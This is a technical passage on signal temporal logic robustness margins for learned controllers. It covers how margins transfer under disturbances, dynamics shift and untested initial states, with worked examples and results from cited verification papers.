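Suppose a policy scores ρ = 1 in 95 of 100 runs and violates the requirement with ρ = −2 in the other 5, so its mean is 0.85. A policy that scores 0.5 in every run never violates the requirement but has a lower mean, so training on expected robustness selects the first policy. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the probability of satisfaction and report mean robustness only as an additional measure. They set negative scores to zero before averaging, which would raise the first policy's mean from 0.85 to 0.95 and hide how bad its failures were.

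In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the version with fixed barrier settings reached a mean of about 0.45 during training, yet some of its ten plotted runs passed through an obstacle.

If ρ has a known maximum M, its mean limits the failure rate. Successful runs contribute at most M each and failures at most zero, so the mean is at most M times the success rate. A mean of 0.85 guarantees a success rate of at least 85% if M = 1, but only 42.5% if M = 2. A mean well below M is therefore weak evidence of reliability.

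Maximising the probability that ρ exceeds a chosen margin r avoids the problem, because a very good run cannot compensate for a failure. With r = 0.4, the steady policy in the example scores 100% and the other 95%. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses similar objectives for timing errors. One is the probability that a run tolerates a given time shift, and another is the lowest ρ over all shifts up to a limit.

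### Margins without contraction

Changing the average does not help if the training runs contain no disturbances. In the running example, every policy u = −kx with k between 0.2 and 2.2 keeps |x| at or below 1, so each has ρ = 1, the highest possible value because the run starts at 1. At k = 0.2 the state stays at 1 and errors accumulate, while at k = 0.7 the closed loop contracts. Both policies receive the same reward, as does a controller that replays stored actions.

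A reward on ρ can favour the more fragile controller. Suppose the requirement is "|x| at most 0.1 at step 5". The stored actions −1.2, 0, 0, 0, 0 bring the state to zero and give ρ = 0.1, the highest possible value, while the feedback policy u = −0.7x gives ρ = 0.069. But the stored actions tolerate a constant motor error of only about 0.013, and the feedback policy tolerates about 0.035. Training on ρ therefore increases the margin here but also makes the separation between the nominal and perturbed trajectories much larger, which the argument for larger margins assumes will not happen.

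### Training under randomised disturbances

Supporters of training on ρ can reply that the simulator should include disturbances. The reward is then the robustness of a disturbed run, which depends on the original margin and on how far the disturbance pushes the trajectory. The table shows the effect in the running example when the constant action error is 0.2 in half of the training runs and −0.2 in the other half.

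| Policy | ρ without error | ρ with error 0.2 | ρ with error −0.2 | Mean ρ in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.2x | 1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| u = −0.3x | 1 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| u = −0.7x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u = −1.2x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four policies earn the same reward unless errors occur, in which case the policies that correct them quickly earn more, although nobody has calculated a contraction rate or a separation bound.

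*Learning When to Act* (2026) provides evidence that randomised training can have this effect, though with a reward that does not use STL. Its policies choose when to update the control signal, and a safety filter intervenes when necessary. When a simulated pendulum had 0.7 times its normal mass, the filter's activation rate was about 30% for policies trained at the normal mass and zero for policies trained with the mass varying randomly between 0.6 and 1.4 times normal. For a cart balancing a pole, the rate fell from 13.9% to 0.16%. Randomisation barely helped a quadrotor, because its policy already coped well. Performance at the normal mass hardly changed in any of the three systems.

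The test mass of 0.7 lies inside the training range, so these results do not show what would happen at 0.5 or 1.6. In the running example, too, rewards inside the training range do not predict performance outside it. The policies u = −0.7x and u = −1.2x receive equal rewards when errors are at most 0.2, but under a constant error of 1.1 the first violates the requirement at step 3, while the second keeps a margin of 0.9. If the objective is a mean, rare disturbances inside the range can also have too little effect on training. A gust that appears in one training run in a thousand and lowers ρ from 1 to −2 reduces the mean by only 0.003, so training may produce a policy that fails in the gust but has a slightly larger margin in ordinary runs.

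## When the dynamics change

A robot may weigh 10 kg in the simulator and 11 kg with its battery and cables. Tyres wear, motors weaken, and every simulator leaves out some friction. A dynamics shift is any such difference between the system used to compute the margin and the system in use. Engineers usually know a shift as a change in a parameter, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, but a margin is a distance between states, so they have to convert between the two to use the margin.

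### Parameters and distances

In the running example, suppose the true coefficient is 1.8 instead of 1.2 and the policy is still u = −0.7x. The closed loop becomes x(t+1) = 1.1x(t), so the state grows by 10% at every step. It passes 2 at step 8 and reaches about 6.7 at step 20. This makes ρ about −4.7, even though the coefficient rose by only 0.6 and the original margin was 1.

The change of 0.6 in the coefficient can't be meaningfully compared with the margin of 1, because the two have different units. If x is a position in metres, the margin is 1 metre, or 100 centimetres. The coefficient multiplies one position to give another, so its value of 1.2 and its change of 0.6 are the same in either unit.

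The effect of the change depends on the state. If the coefficient rises by c, the next state is 1.2x + u + cx, so the change acts like an action error of size c|x|. With c = 0.6, this error is 0.6 at the first step and about 1.17 at the eighth, because earlier errors have made the state larger. Similarly, a vehicle that is 10% heavier than its model accelerates about 9% less than expected for the same force, so the error is small in gentle driving and large in emergency braking.

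For this policy, the state at step t is (a − 0.7)^t, where a is the coefficient. It stays at or below 2 for 20 steps if a − 0.7 is at most 2^(1/20), or about 1.035, so the highest tolerable coefficient is about 1.735. Over 5 steps the limit is about 1.849, and over 100 steps about 1.707, although the margin is 1 in each case. The limit also depends on the controller.

| Controller | Margin when a = 1.2 | Highest coefficient over 20 steps | Tolerated increase |
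|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.3x | 1 | 1.335 | 0.135 |
| u = −0.7x | 1 | 1.735 | 0.535 |
| u = −1.2x | 1 | 2.235 | 1.035 |
| Stored actions from u = −0.7x | 1 | 1.225 | 0.025 |

All four controllers have the same margin, but the largest tolerated increase is about 40 times the smallest.

The margin becomes useful once we know how far the trajectory moves. With a coefficient of 1.5, the policy u = −0.7x produces the trajectory 0.8^t. Its largest distance from the original is 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, at step 2, so the requirement holds with a margin of at least 1 − 0.39 = 0.61. With a coefficient of 1.7, the state stays at 1 and the distance reaches just under 1 at step 20, so the original margin of 1 is barely enough to guarantee the requirement. For coefficients between 1.7 and 1.735, the requirement still holds, but the distance is too large for the margin to guarantee it.

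Another option is to measure tolerance in the units of the parameters instead of as a distance, as Zhang and colleagues do. One of their examples is a simulated four-wheeled car that must drive between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. They represent the difference between simulator and reality by two multipliers, one on the steering command and one on the speed command. They use an inner search for a violating run at given values of the multipliers, and an outer search for the smallest change in the multipliers that allows such a run. Small changes matter most because they are the most likely in practice. In the running example, an ideal search would return an increase of just over 0.535, which an engineer could compare directly with the expected error in the coefficient. With several parameters, someone still has to decide how to weigh a change in one against a change in another.

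### Bounding the separation for every allowed parameter

For linear systems, there is a worst-case method that converts parameter ranges into a distance. Fainekos and Pappas, in *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems* (2009), consider systems of the form

dx/dt = A(p(t)) x,

where the parameters p are unknown and may change during the run, but each stays within a known range. They pick nominal values for the parameters, which gives an ordinary linear system with constant coefficients, and then bound how far the real system can stray from it.

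The bound comes from a bisimulation function V of the nominal and real states, like the one Rajhans describes. Here V bounds the squared distance between the outputs, so d comes from the square root of V. The same V has to work for every allowed set of parameters.

There are infinitely many such sets, but it is enough to check the extreme ones. Fainekos and Pappas require that A change linearly with each parameter when the others stay fixed. For a given pair of states, the rate of change of V is then greatest when every parameter is at one end of its range. Five parameters have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of extremes, which a standard optimisation program can handle. Ten have 1,024, so the method requires a lot of computation for systems with many uncertain parameters.

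The next step is to compute the separation bound d. For each possible initial state of the real system, one chooses the nominal initial state that minimizes V, and d is the square root of the largest of these minimum values. Every real trajectory is therefore within d of some nominal trajectory. If all nominal trajectories satisfy the formula tightened by d, then all real trajectories satisfy the original formula.

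Fainekos and Pappas apply the method to a circuit model of a high-voltage transmission line. It has five sections, each with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor, and an input voltage that jumps to 1. No voltage may exceed 2 in magnitude, and the voltage at the far end must settle between 0.8 and 1.2 within 3 time units. (Their text gives the band as 0.75 to 1.25, but their formula uses the narrower one.) Each of the five capacitances may vary independently over time by about 0.5% of its nominal value. The initial voltages are also uncertain, and the table shows the results for four ranges.

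| Initial voltages between | Separation bound d | Simulations needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.1124 | 1 |
| −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.1150 | 1 |
| −0.06 and 0.06 | 0.1198 | 33 |
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1281 | 1,057 |

The circuit meets the requirement in all four cases. In the first, one simulation is enough to prove this for every initial state and every way the capacitances could vary. In the last, the proof takes more than a thousand simulations, because there are more initial states to cover and the tightened formula leaves a smaller margin around each simulated trajectory.

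The 0.5% uncertainty in the capacitances uses up much of the permitted band. The band extends 0.2 on either side of 1, so a d of 0.1124 takes 56% of it and a d of 0.1281 takes 64%. With the larger d, the nominal voltage has to settle between about 0.93 and 1.07. If d grew in proportion to the uncertainty, an uncertainty of just under 1% would leave no band. The bound hardly depends on the range of initial voltages, probably because the circuit always starts about 1 unit below the voltage at which it settles, and the effect of a wrong coefficient is proportional to that gap.

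Some nonlinear systems can be treated as linear ones with an uncertain parameter. In another example, one equation contains the term 0.05 sin²(x₂)x₁. Since sin² lies between 0 and 1, Fainekos and Pappas replace it with a parameter p(t) that can take any value in that range. Every trajectory of the original system is then also a trajectory of the linear system for some p(t). The requirement is for x₂ to stay between −0.6 and 0.6 at all times, and for both states to stay between −0.4 and 0.4 from time 8 onwards. The bound on the distance from the nominal trajectories is 0.2125, so the nominal trajectories must stay within about ±0.39 for the first condition and ±0.19 for the second. Fainekos and Pappas prove with 13 simulations that they meet these tighter limits.

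The same method could in principle replace a neural-network policy with a range of slopes. But it ignores which slope goes with which state, and one function V has to work for all combinations. A wide range would probably give either a very large d or no suitable V.

### Transferring a margin between two systems

When no such model exists, an engineer can run both systems and measure how far apart their trajectories are. Qin and colleagues give each pair of runs the same random inputs, such as the initial state and disturbances, and record the sup distance between the two trajectories. They then use conformal prediction to compute a bound d from these distances, such that the distance for a new pair exceeds d with at most a chosen probability.

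Their Theorem 1 uses this bound to transfer a margin. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the random trajectories of the first and second systems. For distance-based predicates, the theorem says that if

P(sup distance between Y₁ and Y₂ ≤ d) ≥ 1 − p₁ and P(ρ(Y₁) ≥ c) ≥ 1 − p₂,

then

P(ρ(Y₂) ≥ c − d) ≥ 1 − p₁ − p₂.

The proof adds upper bounds on the probabilities of two failures. The trajectories are more than d apart with probability at most p₁, and the first has robustness below c with probability at most p₂. With probability at least 1 − p₁ − p₂, neither happens, so the first trajectory has robustness at least c and the second's robustness is at most d lower.

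Suppose a factory builds machines like the running example, with coefficients spread evenly between 1.2 and 1.8. The first system is the model with coefficient 1.2, which always has ρ = 1, so c = 1 and p₂ = 0. In 80% of machines, the coefficient is at most 1.68 and the trajectory stays within about 0.87 of the model's. The theorem then guarantees a margin of at least 0.13 with probability at least 80%. The true probability that a machine meets the requirement is about 89%, since every coefficient up to 1.735 is acceptable.

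The gap can be much wider. In one of the case studies by Qin and colleagues, a simulated vehicle moves across a plane, turning on a fixed schedule, and has to pass through 50 regions in order. The two systems use different feedback controllers for its speed. With 2,000 calibration runs, the first system's robustness was at least 0.31 and the paired trajectories were within 0.71 of each other, each with 95% probability. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the second system's robustness is at least −0.40 with 90% probability, which does not show that it meets the requirement. Accepting a 20% chance that a pair is farther apart than the distance bound d lowers d only to 0.59, so the robustness bound is still negative.

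Qin and colleagues also estimated a lower bound on the second system's robustness directly from its own runs and got 0.11. The system was not entirely safe, since robustness averaged about −0.02 over its worst runs, but it did far better than the transferred bound suggests. The two controllers can drive the vehicle along different paths through the same regions, and the sup distance counts all of that difference as a loss of robustness.

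They also compare two learned lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car must stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre, and d is 1.88. Each run starts at a random offset between −1 and 1, so in 5% of runs the car starts at least 0.95 from the centre. Even a perfect first controller could therefore guarantee a robustness of at most 2.25 − 0.95 = 1.3 with 95% probability. Subtracting d gives −0.58, so no margin the first controller could achieve would transfer to the second.

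Transfer is most useful when an engineer has thousands of simulations of an old version and makes a small change, because the same few paired runs can be used for every formula the old version has passed. For inputs with no known distribution, such as deliberate attacks, Qin and colleagues define a stricter variant that uses the largest distance over all possible inputs, which is harder to estimate.

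### Assuming a bound on the shift in probabilities

Pairing requires the same inputs in both systems, but a simulated gust of wind can't be reproduced outdoors. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) avoid pairing by assuming a known bound on the divergence between the distributions of trajectories in the simulator and in use. A divergence measures how differently two distributions assign probability. One divergence they consider is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

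If the total variation distance between the distributions of simulated and real runs is at most ε, an event's probability in reality is at most ε below its probability in the simulator. For example, if 97% of simulated runs satisfy a formula and ε is 0.05, at least 92% of real runs do. This bound is the same whether the simulated runs pass with margins of 0.01 or 10.

Zhao and colleagues instead use the robustness value to predict, during a run, whether the rest of it will meet the requirement. A neural network forecasts the remaining trajectory, and the monitor computes the forecast's ρ. The monitor then subtracts a correction C, which is calculated from how much such forecasts overestimated the true ρ in past simulated runs. C is large enough to cover this error with a chosen probability, such as 80%. If the result is still positive, the run will satisfy the formula with at least that probability.

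To allow for the shift, the monitor uses a larger C. With 1,500 simulated runs and no shift, the C for 80% coverage is the 1,201st smallest error. With ε = 0.051, C has to cover about 85% of simulated errors, so it becomes the 1,278th smallest. A larger forecast margin can make up for a larger C only while ε is below the permitted failure probability, here 20%. Once ε reaches that level, C would have to cover all possible errors, so it is infinite and no margin is large enough.

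In a simple test, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to a recorded altitude curve. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the simulator and 3.5 feet in use, and they estimated ε at 0.142. Only the monitor with the larger C reached the intended 80%, so the ordinary guarantee failed under even this modest change in noise.

The value 0.051 comes from a simulated robot arm that picks up a box, shows it to an inspector at a moderate speed and puts it down at a target. In the simulator, the box starts at a random point in a square 20 cm wide. In use, the square is shifted by 1 cm in both directions. The two squares share 90.25% of their area, so the total variation between the starting positions alone is 0.0975. The estimate is lower because it compares only the forecast errors, which can differ less than the trajectories do. A shift of only 2.2 cm in both directions would raise the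 total variation between the starting positions to about 0.21. A bound on the total variation between the trajectory distributions would then be too large to give an 80% guarantee.

Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from 800 trajectories from each distribution to check their method. An engineer with 800 trajectories from the real system could calibrate the monitor on those and would not need ε. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter in practice, so a guarantee for "ε at most 0.05" applies to real runs only if there is some other reason to believe that figure.

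Later work extends the method but keeps this assumption. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to groups of drones, using a logic that can also describe which drones are in contact with each other. One example of a shift in the paper is a drone that deliberately ignores its instructions. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often do not know ε exactly beforehand.

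In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh use the same assumption to produce a region in state space. They train a neural network to predict trajectories, compute all the states that its predictions can reach, and enlarge this set to cover the prediction errors. A real trajectory stays inside the enlarged set with at least the chosen probability, so a formula that holds for every signal in the set also holds for the real system with at least that probability. The permitted failure probability must again exceed the total variation.

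These sets can be much larger than necessary. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) makes them smaller by using principal component analysis to find the directions in which prediction errors tend to occur together. A box aligned with those directions fits the errors more closely than one aligned with the original axes. The paper also trains several small networks for successive parts of the trajectory instead of one large one, and tests the method on systems with up to 27 state variables.

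*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) replaces the assumed bound with an estimate. The method uses a limited number of trajectories from the new conditions to estimate how much more or less likely each kind of trajectory has become, then weights the old data accordingly. It uses these weights to calibrate STL formulas that classify trajectories, and does not verify controllers.

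### Close trajectories and close distributions

Neither a bound on the distance between paired runs nor a bound on divergence implies the other. Qin and colleagues prove this with two small examples. In the first, one system always outputs 0 and the other always outputs a small number ε. Their trajectories are never more than ε apart, but they have no outcome in common, so their Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. In the second, each system independently outputs a number drawn uniformly between 0 and a. The distributions are identical, so every divergence is zero, yet if a = 10, about 81% of paired outputs are more than 1 apart.

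The running example behaves like the first case. If the coefficient changes from 1.2 to 1.21, the trajectory changes from 0.5^t to 0.51^t, and the two are never more than about 0.01 apart. A margin of 1 therefore stays at or above about 0.99. But both systems are deterministic and their trajectories differ, so the total variation distance between them is 1, its maximum, and a method based on total variation gives no guarantee.

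A robot that passes an obstacle on the left or the right at random, with a margin of 0.5 metres either way, illustrates the second case. An identical robot that chooses its side independently has the same chance of success. But in half of the paired runs, the two robots pass on opposite sides and are metres apart, so a transferred margin would be negative.

Paired distances are therefore better suited to small, consistent changes in the dynamics, such as a slightly heavier load, and the margin is useful there because it is also a distance. A divergence bound is less suitable for these changes because, in a system with very little noise, a heavier load can move every trajectory to a place where the old distribution had almost no probability, however short the move is. Divergence bounds work better for changes in how often familiar situations occur, such as more rainy days in the same city.

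### Stress tests of a learned F-16 controller

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested a policy under several changes at once. They trained it with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to control the throttle of a simulated F-16. Of the aircraft's state variables, only airspeed and engine power vary in the simulation. The policy must keep the airspeed close to a target, normally 500 feet per second, during the last seconds of a 60-second run.

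The error is the difference from the target as a fraction of the target. ρ is the width of the permitted band minus the worst error in the final window, so a band of 5% and a worst error of 0.6% give ρ = 0.044. Beirami and Islam tested the policy without retraining, with 20 runs per condition. The last column of the table is the band minus the mean ρ.

| Condition | Band | Final window | Runs that passed | Mean ρ | Mean worst error |
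|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5% | 10 s | 100% | 0.044 | 0.006 |
| Mild stress | 4% | 8 s | 100% | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Moderate stress | 3% | 6 s | 90% | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Strong stress | 2% | 5 s | 60% | 0.006 | 0.014 |

The strong condition combines a different aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, sensor noise, delays and a sudden change of target during the run. The requirement also became stricter, so the fall from 100% to 60% can't be attributed to these disturbances alone. Narrowing the band from 5% to 2% lowers every ρ by 0.03, so the nominal runs would have had a mean of about 0.014 even without disturbances. The shorter window can't have lowered this mean, since it leaves out some moments and adds none. Of the total fall of 0.038 in mean ρ, the narrower band therefore accounts for 0.030 and the disturbances for at least 0.008.

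The averages also limit how many of the eight failures each change could have caused alone. In the nominal runs the worst errors average 0.006, so at most six of the 20 can be above 0.02. The narrower band alone could therefore have caused at most six failures, so the disturbances must have contributed. In the strong condition the 20 worst errors total about 0.28, and eight of them are above 0.02. If five were above 0.05, these eight would total more than 0.31. So at most four runs can have broken the original 5% limit in the final 5 seconds, and at least half of the failures depended on the narrower band.

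Between moderate and strong stress, the pass rate fell from 90% to 60%, but the mean worst error stayed at 0.014. Much of that fall probably comes from the band too. Rescoring the recorded runs with the 5% band would show whether it does, without new simulations. Separating the effect of the change in target from that of the changes in dynamics would require new runs, because the strong condition introduces both together.

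Beirami and Islam also tested two filters, called shields, that can change the policy's throttle command. One limits how fast the throttle can move. The other predicts the airspeed over the next few steps and picks a command that keeps the worst predicted ρ positive where possible. In nominal conditions, the policy had the same mean ρ, 0.044, with either shield and without one, but under strong stress it passed 60% of runs alone, 75% with the first shield and 95% with the second.

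With 20 runs each, the difference between 60% and 95% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 75% and 95% could easily be. The two shields also had the same mean ρ under strong stress, 0.017, despite their different pass rates. The second shield's prediction errors come from runs in nominal conditions, and the study gives no bound on the divergence between those conditions and the stress tests. The conformal guarantee therefore does not extend to these disturbances, and the second shield's 95% is an experimental result for them.

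## When the initial state was not tested

Even when the dynamics match the model exactly, a controller tested from one initial state will usually have to start from others. With a margin of 1, the theorem covers a new trajectory only if the whole trajectory stays less than 1 away from the tested one. Starting less than 1 away is not enough, because the two trajectories may later be 1 or more apart.

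### One new start, three controllers

In the running example, the tested run starts at 1 and has a margin of 1. The table compares three controllers when the state starts at 1.5 instead. The first is the feedback policy u = −0.7x. The second is a cut-off policy that takes the same action while |x| is at most 1.4 and outputs zero above it. The third replays the actions from the tested run.

| Step | Feedback | Cut-off policy | Stored actions |
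|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 2.16 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 2.59 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 6.45 | 2.15 |

From the tested start, all three controllers produce the same trajectory, so they have the same margin. From an initial state of 1.5, the new trajectory starts 0.5 away from the old one. Feedback halves this gap at every step, and the new trajectory keeps a margin of 0.5. The cut-off policy takes no action, so the state grows by a fifth at every step and violates the requirement at step 2. The stored actions violate it at step 8.

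With the stored actions, the gap grows by a factor of about 38 over 20 steps, so the margin guarantees the requirement only for starts within about 0.026 of the tested one. The cut-off policy allows much larger changes, because it brings every start up to 1.4 back towards zero. But a start of 1.4 leads to 0.7 at the next step, while a start of 1.401 leads to 1.681 and then to 2.017. Two starts on either side of 1.4 have next states almost 1 apart, however close the starts are, so the trajectory depends discontinuously on the start. The tested run could not reveal this, because its state never exceeded 1.

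### Covering every start with finitely many simulations

Fainekos, Girard and Pappas (2006) show in *Temporal Logic Verification Using Simulation* how to verify a whole set of initial states when the closed loop has no such jumps. They apply a bisimulation function V, like the one in Rajhans's account, to two trajectories of the same system. V is at least the distance between the outputs and never increases, so its value at the two initial states, V(a, b), bounds that distance for the whole run. The bound is zero when the initial states coincide.

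V does not have to shrink over time, so requiring such a function is a weaker condition than contraction. For example, two trajectories of a frictionless linear oscillator do not converge, but a suitably weighted distance between them stays constant and can serve as V.

For a linear system dx/dt = Ax with output y = Cx, one can look for a function of the form

V(a, b) = √((a − b)ᵀ M (a − b)),

where M is a symmetric matrix of weights. V is at least the output distance if M − CᵀC has no negative eigenvalues, and it never increases if AᵀM + MA has no positive ones. For some nonlinear systems, one can find V by requiring certain polynomials to be sums of squares, which makes them non-negative everywhere.

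If a simulation from initial state a satisfies the formula with margin ρ, the trajectory from any initial state b with V(a, b) < ρ also satisfies it. To verify a closed and bounded set of initial states, one chooses a radius δ and initial states a₁, …, a_r such that every b in the set has V(aᵢ, b) ≤ δ for some i. If the simulation from each aᵢ has a margin above δ, every trajectory that starts in the set satisfies the formula.

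A finite number of simulations is always enough to cover the set at a given δ. V is continuous and equals zero when its two arguments coincide, so for some distance ν, any two starts at most ν apart have V at most δ. One can then choose starts one at a time, each more than ν from all the earlier ones. This process must stop, because a bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart. When it stops, every start in the set is within ν of a chosen one.

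Nobody knows the right δ in advance, so Fainekos, Girard and Pappas begin with a large one and typically a single simulation. If the simulation from an initial state has negative ρ, that state is a counterexample and the search ends. If ρ is above δ, the algorithm has verified the whole neighbourhood of that state. Otherwise, it covers the neighbourhood again with a smaller δ. It stops after a set number of rounds. If some neighbourhoods are still undecided, it returns the part of the initial set that it has verified.

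The running example illustrates this in discrete time. Suppose the feedback policy must bring |x| to at most 0.1 within 5 steps from every start between 0 and 2. The distance |a − b| is a valid V, because each step halves it. A simulation from a has ρ = 0.1 − a/32, since the state after 5 steps is a/32. The table shows the algorithm's progress when each round halves δ.

| δ | Simulations | Neighbourhoods that pass | Neighbourhoods left to divide |
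|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.0625 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.03125 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The proof takes 43 simulations. If the target is |x| at most 0.2 instead of 0.1, every margin rises by 0.1, and the algorithm finishes at δ = 0.125 after 15 simulations. Larger margins allow larger neighbourhoods, so fewer are needed to cover the set.

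Most of this work is unnecessary, because V does not account for the shrinking gap between trajectories. By step 5, two trajectories that started 1 apart are 1/32, or about 0.031, apart. The simulation from 1 has a score of 0.069 at that step, so it alone proves the requirement for every start between 0 and 2.

Later methods use such time-varying bounds, called discrepancy functions. The bound may also grow, so these methods can work for an unstable system over a limited time. For the stored actions, for example, the bound at step t is 1.2^t times the initial gap. Early tools required the user to supply the discrepancy function, but *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015) computes one automatically for each region the simulation passes through.

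### What determines the number of simulations

Fainekos, Girard and Pappas tested their algorithm on a model of an electrical transmission line with 81 state variables. The line starts at rest with an input between −0.2 and 0.2 volts, and the input then jumps to 1 volt. The output must settle between 0.8 and 1.2 volts within T nanoseconds, and its magnitude must never exceed a limit θ. The table gives the result and the number of simulations for nine versions of the requirement.

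| Limit θ | T = 0.8 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 volts | violated, 1 | violated, 7 | violated, 7 |
| 1.5 volts | violated, 1 | satisfied, 15 | satisfied, 9 |
| 1.6 volts | violated, 1 | satisfied, 15 | satisfied, 7 |

"Violated" means at least one initial state fails. With T = 0.8, the first simulation was a counterexample. With θ = 1.4 and a longer T, the algorithm had to search for one, which suggests that only some initial states exceed the limit. Among the satisfied versions, relaxing T from 1.2 to 1.6 reduced the number of simulations. Raising θ reduced it only when T was 1.6. At T = 1.2, the settling time probably had the smaller margin, and ρ depends only on the smaller margin.

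So few simulations were enough for 81 variables because the initial input voltage determines all of them. The possible initial states form a line segment, and halving δ about doubles the number of simulations needed to cover it. In the related circuit that Fainekos and Pappas verified with uncertain capacitances, five initial voltages varied independently. Halving the range of each divides the initial set into 2⁵ = 32 parts. This matches the number of simulations they needed for the two largest initial sets, which were 33 (1 + 32) and 1,057 (1 + 32 + 1,024). One more round would have added 32,768. With ten independent voltages, the third round alone would take about a million simulations.

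The transmission-line proof covers the output at the sampled times, which are 0.02 nanoseconds apart, and it treats the simulated values as exact. *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) includes the simulator's numerical error in the bound. When its algorithm cannot decide a neighbourhood, it halves the radius, the permitted numerical error and the time step together.

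### Contact, mode switches and abrupt policies

The finite cover depends on V being continuous, but V cannot be continuous under the cut-off policy. Over 20 steps, a trajectory that starts just above 1.4 ends near 53.7, while one that starts at exactly 1.4 ends near zero. V(1.4, b) must therefore be at least about 53.7 for every b just above 1.4, although V(1.4, 1.4) is zero.

Physical contact can have the same effect. A walking robot that lifts its foot slightly too low trips on a step it would otherwise have cleared. A thermostat, a gearbox or a safety controller that takes over at a threshold also switches between modes, so two trajectories that reach the threshold at different times, or on different sides, follow different dynamics for a while.

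A jump in the policy can make the method fail even when every start is safe. Suppose a policy uses u = −0.7x up to |x| = 1.4 and the stronger u = −1.2x beyond it. A start of 1.4 leads to 0.7 and a start of 1.401 leads to 0, and both trajectories stay below 2. The trajectory from 1.4 has a margin of 0.6, but the two trajectories are 0.7 apart after one step, so the margin cannot certify the trajectory from 1.401.

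One remedy is to limit each neighbourhood to initial states whose trajectories make the same switches, in the same order, as the simulated one. *Temporal Logic Inference for Hybrid System Observation with Spatial and Temporal Uncertainties* (2020) describes this approach for systems with several modes, each with its own bisimulation function. Every trajectory from such a neighbourhood also stays close to the simulated one. Rajhans notes a similarity to temporal logic, in that being in a mode is like satisfying a predicate and switching times act as timing constraints. A simulated trajectory thus needs enough distance from unintended switches as well as from violations.

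For the policy with two strengths, a simulation from 1 has a margin of 1 but verifies only starts between 0.6 and 1.4, because starts above 1.4 use the other mode. A second simulation, from 1.7, verifies starts between 1.4 and 2, and the start at exactly 1.4 needs its own simulation. With two or more state variables, the boundary between modes is a curve or surface instead of a point. A finite number of ellipsoids, each on one side of the boundary, cannot cover all the space next to it, so a thin strip of starts remains unverified unless someone analyses the boundary separately.

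Learned policies can change abruptly in two ways. A policy that picks from a short list of actions, such as "left" and "right", jumps wherever its choice changes. A network with a continuous output doesn't jump, but it can be very steep. If the cut-off policy reduced its action smoothly to zero between 1.4 and 1.41, the closed loop would stretch gaps in that range about 99-fold in a single step. A finite cover would then exist in principle for any δ, but the starts near 1.4 would have to be extremely close together. Computing V also requires a model of the policy, and the standard methods for linear and polynomial systems do not directly apply to a large neural network.

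### Testing random starts

Random testing needs no V. An engineer draws n starts independently from some distribution, runs the policy from each and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

After n successes and no failures, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, because at any higher rate n successes would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The bound is 1% for 300 successful runs and about 6% for the 50 successful trials of the four-legged robot described earlier. Supporting a failure rate of at most 0.01% takes about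 30,000 runs without a failure.

The bound applies to any policy, however abrupt, and the work required does not grow with the number of state variables. But the bound does not use the margins, whereas with a bisimulation function, a run with a larger margin verifies a larger neighbourhood.

The runs must be independent, and the starts must come from the distribution the engineer cares about. Repeating the tested start 300 times in a simulator without randomness produces the same run 300 times, which provides no more evidence than one run. Suppose the cut-off policy faces starts drawn uniformly between 0.401 and 1.401. It fails only above 1.4, which is 0.1% of starts, so there is about a 74% chance that all 300 runs pass. The resulting 1% bound is correct for that distribution, but if starts in use are spread uniformly between 1 and 2, the policy fails on 60% of them.

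Even when the tested starts come from the right distribution, a low failure rate does not determine the result from one particular start. In this example, the policy fails every time from 1.4005, despite 300 successes from other starts. Lindemann and colleagues draw the same distinction in their survey between verification that checks all possible behaviours and statistical verification, which checks a fraction 1 − δ of them (δ here is a probability, not a radius). A cover gives a verdict for every start in the set, but it requires a bound on the separation. Random testing can be done without that bound, as long as the system can be run, but it only supports a conclusion about a proportion of starts.

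### Starts from which no policy can succeed

From some initial states, no policy can prevent failure. In the running example, suppose the motor is weaker, so |u| cannot exceed 0.3. If the state is 1.5, the strongest correction gives 1.2 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.5, so the state stays where it is. Above 1.5, the state grows even under the strongest correction. A start of 1.6 passes 2 by step 9 under any policy. That start is only 0.6 from the tested one, whose trajectory still has a margin of 1 with the weaker motor. The highest start from which some policy can satisfy the 20-step requirement is about 1.513.

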